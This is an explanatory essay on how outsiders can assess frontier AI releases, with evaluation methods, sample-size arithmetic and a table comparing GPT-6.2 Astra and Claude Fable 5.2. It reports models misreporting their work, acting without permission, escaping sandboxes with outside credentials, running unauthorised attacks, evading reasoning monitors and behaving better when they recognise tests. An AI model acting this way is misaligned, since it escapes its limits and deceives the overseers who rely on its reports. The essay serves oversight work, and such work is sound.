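The EU's Digital Services Act has required audits for longer than any law on advanced AI. Very large online platforms must choose and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of the platform's duties. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave several of the largest platforms negative conclusions on some duties.

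So auditors paid by the companies they audit will sometimes report failures. The auditors in Gujarat also reported some, but only repeat measurements revealed how many they had missed, and nobody has published a comparable check of the platform audits. An overall negative opinion could also mean anything from one late form to a serious failure to protect children, and readers have to read the individual conclusions to tell which.

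Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. What the audits can verify will depend largely on whether auditors can examine internal models and staffing, or only check that the company followed a policy it wrote itself. California's registry of AI auditors should make it easier to find out who does this work, but registration alone doesn't change who pays the auditors or what they are allowed to see.

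Until such laws take effect, the main American commitment is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI selected the four organisations and agreed the scope of their work, so it has largely decided for itself what keeping those commitments involves.

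### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Developers have real reasons to keep some findings confidential. A detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it before the company fixes it. McCandlish gave another reason for Anthropic's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger that METR was worried about.

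Evaluators can also leak sensitive information. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers, who could otherwise train models on them.

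McCandlish's argument is plausible but also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. It is much stronger for technical details, such as which training method produced a gain, than for facts about safety practice. A rival learns nothing useful from how many staff tested a model, whether they asked for a delay, or how many known faults remained at launch.

When a company removes the evidence behind an evaluation, the public can't check the evaluation for mistakes. METR said its view of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's progress had changed several times as it received more information, and that it was not confident in its latest view. Another group of experts might have interpreted the same data differently. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised an analysis by Anthropic, but that can't replace a review of the evidence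 by another outside group.

More people could check the evidence without it being made public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a shorter version to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its legal powers to obtain METR's full report on Anthropic. California is already suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can demand records that evaluators' contracts would not let them publish.

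Companies could publish some useful facts without disclosing secrets. For example, OpenAI could have let the two pilot researchers return for a few days to attack the repaired safeguards, then published how many of the fixes worked.

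## How can an outsider assess one release, step by step?

Much of the work of assessing a release happens before and after launch. An assessor who starts on launch day reads the developer's account first and may then ask only about what it covers.

### Before release: list the promises and fix the questions

The assessor starts with a dated list of the developer's promises. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. Models with Critical capability also need safeguards during development. The exact wording matters because "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to decide how much is enough.

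An outsider can judge a release only against promises made before its launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. But OpenAI published that post on 18 November, around the time it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so these reviews belong on the list of promises for the next release.

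Known faults in earlier versions are a good source of questions. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In October, an assessor could have written these questions about the next version:

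- On the same tests, how often does each version act without permission or misreport its work?
- What result counted as a pass, and when did OpenAI choose it?
- Did OpenAI run the tests on the version it released?
- Does the new version give up more easily on hard tasks? (OpenAI had described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.)
- Who approved the release, and did anyone object?

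For each question, the assessor writes down which answer would be bad news, then posts the list or emails it to someone to create a dated record. Otherwise the assessor may be tempted to drop the questions that the developer didn't answer.

### On release day: save the documents and record what is absent

The assessor should save the system card, safety framework and launch post within hours of release, because companies can edit them. OpenAI changed a passage about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases the change as going from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He thought it made little difference, but judging that required seeing both versions.

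Storing each file with its hash helps reveal later edits, because the hash is a code computed from the file's contents and changes if a single character does. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps a public log of this kind. It recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 card between 2 and 5 September that affected only references and links, so an edit isn't suspicious in itself.

The assessor can use the previous system card as a checklist to find what is missing from the new one. For Claude Fable 5.2, the previous card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. If a test appears in the old card but not in the new one, the developer may have dropped it, replaced it or reported it elsewhere. The assessor marks the test "absent" and asks which of these happened.

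### Compare the promises with what happened

The assessor then marks each promise as kept, broken or can't tell. Fable 5.2 shows why the assessor should look beyond the system card. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI research that applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a specified acceleration in progress. In the card, Anthropic decided that the model hadn't triggered the threshold, because the company believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research.

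Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the estimate of 1.88 times didn't rule out a doubling, because its 95 percent range was 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The company now said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The two statements may be compatible, since the card was about one model's effect so far and the filing was about the future. But the threshold also covers expectations, so someone who read only the card would have reached the wrong answer. Financial filings are therefore worth reading if a company sells shares or is about to.

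### Grade the evidence for each claim

A single claim can rest on anything from a sentence in a launch post to a test that anyone can repeat. Five grades are enough to keep these apart:

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Asserted | The company states a conclusion without the method or results |
| Documented | The company publishes its method, results and the version it tested |
| Checked by a chosen outsider | The company decided who would test the claim |
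| Checked by an unchosen outsider | Someone tested it without needing the company's permission |
| Reproducible | Anyone with access to the product can repeat the test |

The grades describe how far readers can trust a claim, so a well-checked claim may still be bad news. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's is graded "asserted". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), those safeguards blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing. That could mean fewer mistaken blocks, weaker protection, or some of both.

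AISI counts as a chosen outsider even though it belongs to the British government. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, although similar American organisations got access. Rivals can be chosen outsiders too. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. A competitor has a motive to find faults, but these two had agreed to the exercise and could each expect to be tested in return.

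An outside evaluator's report may also repeat claims that the evaluator didn't check. In the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from METR's report on Mythos 5.2, METR gives its own view that the model is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It attributes better results on AI research tasks to Anthropic ("Anthropic reports"), so only the first claim has had an outside check.

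Outside testers sometimes disagree with the company or with each other. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. SecureBio found both gains and losses. An assessor should record all three results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

### A failure rate of zero

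After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than Sol.

Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have had no evidence of a problem. But such a result is evidence that no problem exists only if the test would probably have found one. The tester can check this by planting known faults and counting how many the test catches. The test also needs enough runs to put a useful limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a customer who runs a million tasks would have 10,000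 failures.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Assessors should apply the same caution to their own tests.

### Make tests comparable across releases

To compare this release with the next one, an assessor needs a fixed set of test prompts. The set should be private so that developers can't train models on it. Others can't reproduce a test with private prompts, so the assessor can publish the method and a few sample prompts now, and the whole set once it is no longer in use. Sending prompts to a company's servers reveals them to the company, so it makes sense to hold some back for later releases.

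Each model should get the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and effort level, which controls how much work the model does before answering, because small differences in settings affect results. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected it to say that the model had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not at "max", the highest setting.

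The assessor also needs to record which safeguards were on and which model answered. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocks 400 of an assessor's 1,140 cybersecurity prompts, and Fable 5.2 blocks 60 percent fewer, or 160. Comparing only the answers would then mix a change in Fable with a change in how often an older model replaced it. A researcher comparing the models has to separate these changes, though a customer may care only about the answers.

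Before grading, someone should remove the model names and shuffle the answers together. Otherwise, a grader who expects the new model to be safer may grade its answers more leniently. Two people should grade each answer independently and report how often they agreed.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to 2 percent of prompts and another to 4 percent. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates. For a test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent two-sided significance level, the standard formula is:

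prompts per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, this gives:

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,310 prompts per model, which should produce about 23 failures from the first model and 46 from the second. With only 400 prompts per model, the expected counts are 4 and 8, and the test would detect the difference about one time in five.

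These numbers assume 1,140 different prompts. Running 114 prompts ten times each also gives 1,140 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the set is worth only about 207 independent answers:

1,140 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 207

Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a model fails every time on a few prompts or occasionally on many. The assessor should average the runs for each prompt before comparing the models. Giving both models the same prompts usually helps too, since some prompts are harder than others.

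Grading mistakes further increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose graders catch 90 percent of dangerous answers but also mark 2 percent of safe ones as dangerous. True rates of 2 and 4 percent would then be measured as about 3.8 and 5.5 percent, and the assessor would need about 2,240 prompts per model.

The computing cost of a test like this is small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each prompt takes 500 tokens and each answer 2,000, 1,140 prompts cost about $96. Two graders who each spend a minute on every answer would need 38 hours in total. Tests in which an agent works for hours on each task cost far more, which is one reason outsiders run few of them.

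### When the model recognises the test

The failure rate in a test depends on how often the model recognises the test as well as on how it behaves. Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of the runs that it treats as tests and 6 percent of those it treats as real work. If it treats 20 percent of runs as tests, the measured failure rate is:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

If the next version treats 60 percent of runs as tests, the measured rate falls to 3 percent, but customers doing real work would still see 6 percent.

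*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised they were being tested.

It helps to check a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Its written reasoning may also not reflect what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases in one length range, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no visible reasoning.

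An outsider can write two versions of each task. One looks like an exam, with an invented company and an obvious temptation to break the rules. The other puts the same temptation into real work, such as an old software repair with the private data removed. If the model breaks the rules more often in the realistic version, the exam version probably understates the danger. If the rates match, the result is somewhat reassuring, although the model may have recognised both as tests.

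### Note staffing changes by function

For each safety function, the assessor records who did the work for the previous release and for this one. The functions should include pre-release testing, filters, monitoring, incident response and the decision to release. A company can answer without naming anyone, for example by confirming that the same team ran the jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) with the same number of people.

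Such a record is more useful for deciding what to ask the company next than for showing that staff cuts made a model less safe. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Weeks earlier, the company had fired three researchers who wanted it to keep models' reasoning visible. But the dismissals may not explain the change, because GPT-6 Astra, released before them, was already much better than Sol at controlling its reasoning. An outsider could ask OpenAI who now maintains the monitors.

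### Follow the release for 90 days

A product can change soon after an assessor tests it. In June 2026, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models, and users couldn't see when the safeguard was operating. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. Within two days of publishing the system card, Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the earlier version.

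The assessor can check for unannounced changes by rerunning the same 100 prompts every week. That is too few to detect a small change in how often a rare failure occurs, but enough to notice if a filter suddenly stops working. Announced changes are easier to follow. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, along with addenda to other system cards. The assessor should keep the dates on test results from before an update and not apply those results to the new version.

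After 7, 30 and 90 days, the assessor downloads the documents again, compares them with the saved copies, and searches for incidents and outside test results. Setting these dates in advance stops anyone from ending the search when the record looks good or bad. The assessor must also use the same period for every release being compared.

The 90-day search is a compromise, and it would have missed the Medicare breach, which became public 97 days after OpenAI's agent first got into the portal. A final check after a year would catch more late disclosures, but by then most customers will have moved to a newer model.

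### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

The table below applies the procedure to two releases from November 2026. The test findings come from the two system cards, as quoted in Mowshowitz's reviews, and from Help Net Security. "Unknown" means these sources don't settle the question, though the company may have disclosed the answer elsewhere. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards.

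| Question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier promise applies? | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at High capability | A threshold for AI research that covers observed or expected acceleration |
| Did the company keep it? | Can't tell, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient | Card: threshold not triggered. Filing a day later: threshold met |
| What danger levels did the company report? | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Second biology threshold not reached; misalignment risk low |
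| Does it stay within its task? | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 |
| Does it report its work accurately? | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles | Unknown |
| How does it compare with the version held back? | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Are the misuse safeguards as strong as before? | Jailbreak resistance got worse; OpenAI partly repaired it | Company says yes; about 55% fewer blocks |
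| Does it recognise tests? | More signs than in GPT-6 Astra | Expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models |
| Which outsiders did the company let test it? | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research and others | AISI, METR, Frontier Design |
| Did they test the released version? | Unknown | METR tested an earlier version; unknown for the others |
| Did an unchosen outsider test its safety? | Unknown | Unknown |
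| Who approved it, and did anyone object? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Which safety functions changed hands? | Safety merged into research in July; catastrophic-risk work divided by subject | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| Did those changes affect this release? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What happened within 90 days? | Unknown until February 2027 | Unknown until February 2027 |

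The table shows that OpenAI disclosed several results that had got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and acted on at least one of them, which counts in favour of the company's honesty. The table doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the faults that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. One of those faults was that the model misreported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra could be a great improvement on that version, but it is more likely to omit obstacles than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

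An outsider can conclude from the table that Fable 5.2's underlying model did much better than Mythos 5.1 on a large test that Anthropic designed and ran. If each model faced 1,800 scenarios, Fable's model failed about 56 and Mythos failed about 378, so chance can't explain the gap. But the table doesn't show whether Fable is safer than Opus 5.5. Fable failed 3.1 percent of the scenarios and Opus failed 3.3 percent, and telling those rates apart would take about 121,000 scenarios per model.

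Test recognition could explain part of Fable's improvement. For it to explain all of the improvement, Fable would have to treat at least 85 percent of the scenarios as tests, never break out in those, and behave as badly as Mythos 5.1 in the rest (3.1 / 21 ≈ 0.15). That seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. METR's findings can't settle this because Anthropic gave METR an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the one it released.

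Both judgements would change most if the companies published how often each released model exceeds its instructions in real work, compared with its predecessor. OpenAI monitors its frontier models across most internal and external uses, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use, so both companies should have at least some of the data. They would also have to publish how many planted violations their monitors catch. A model should be less likely to behave as if it is being tested when it is doing real work, so a fall in the rate of real violations would be much better evidence than another good score in a simulation.
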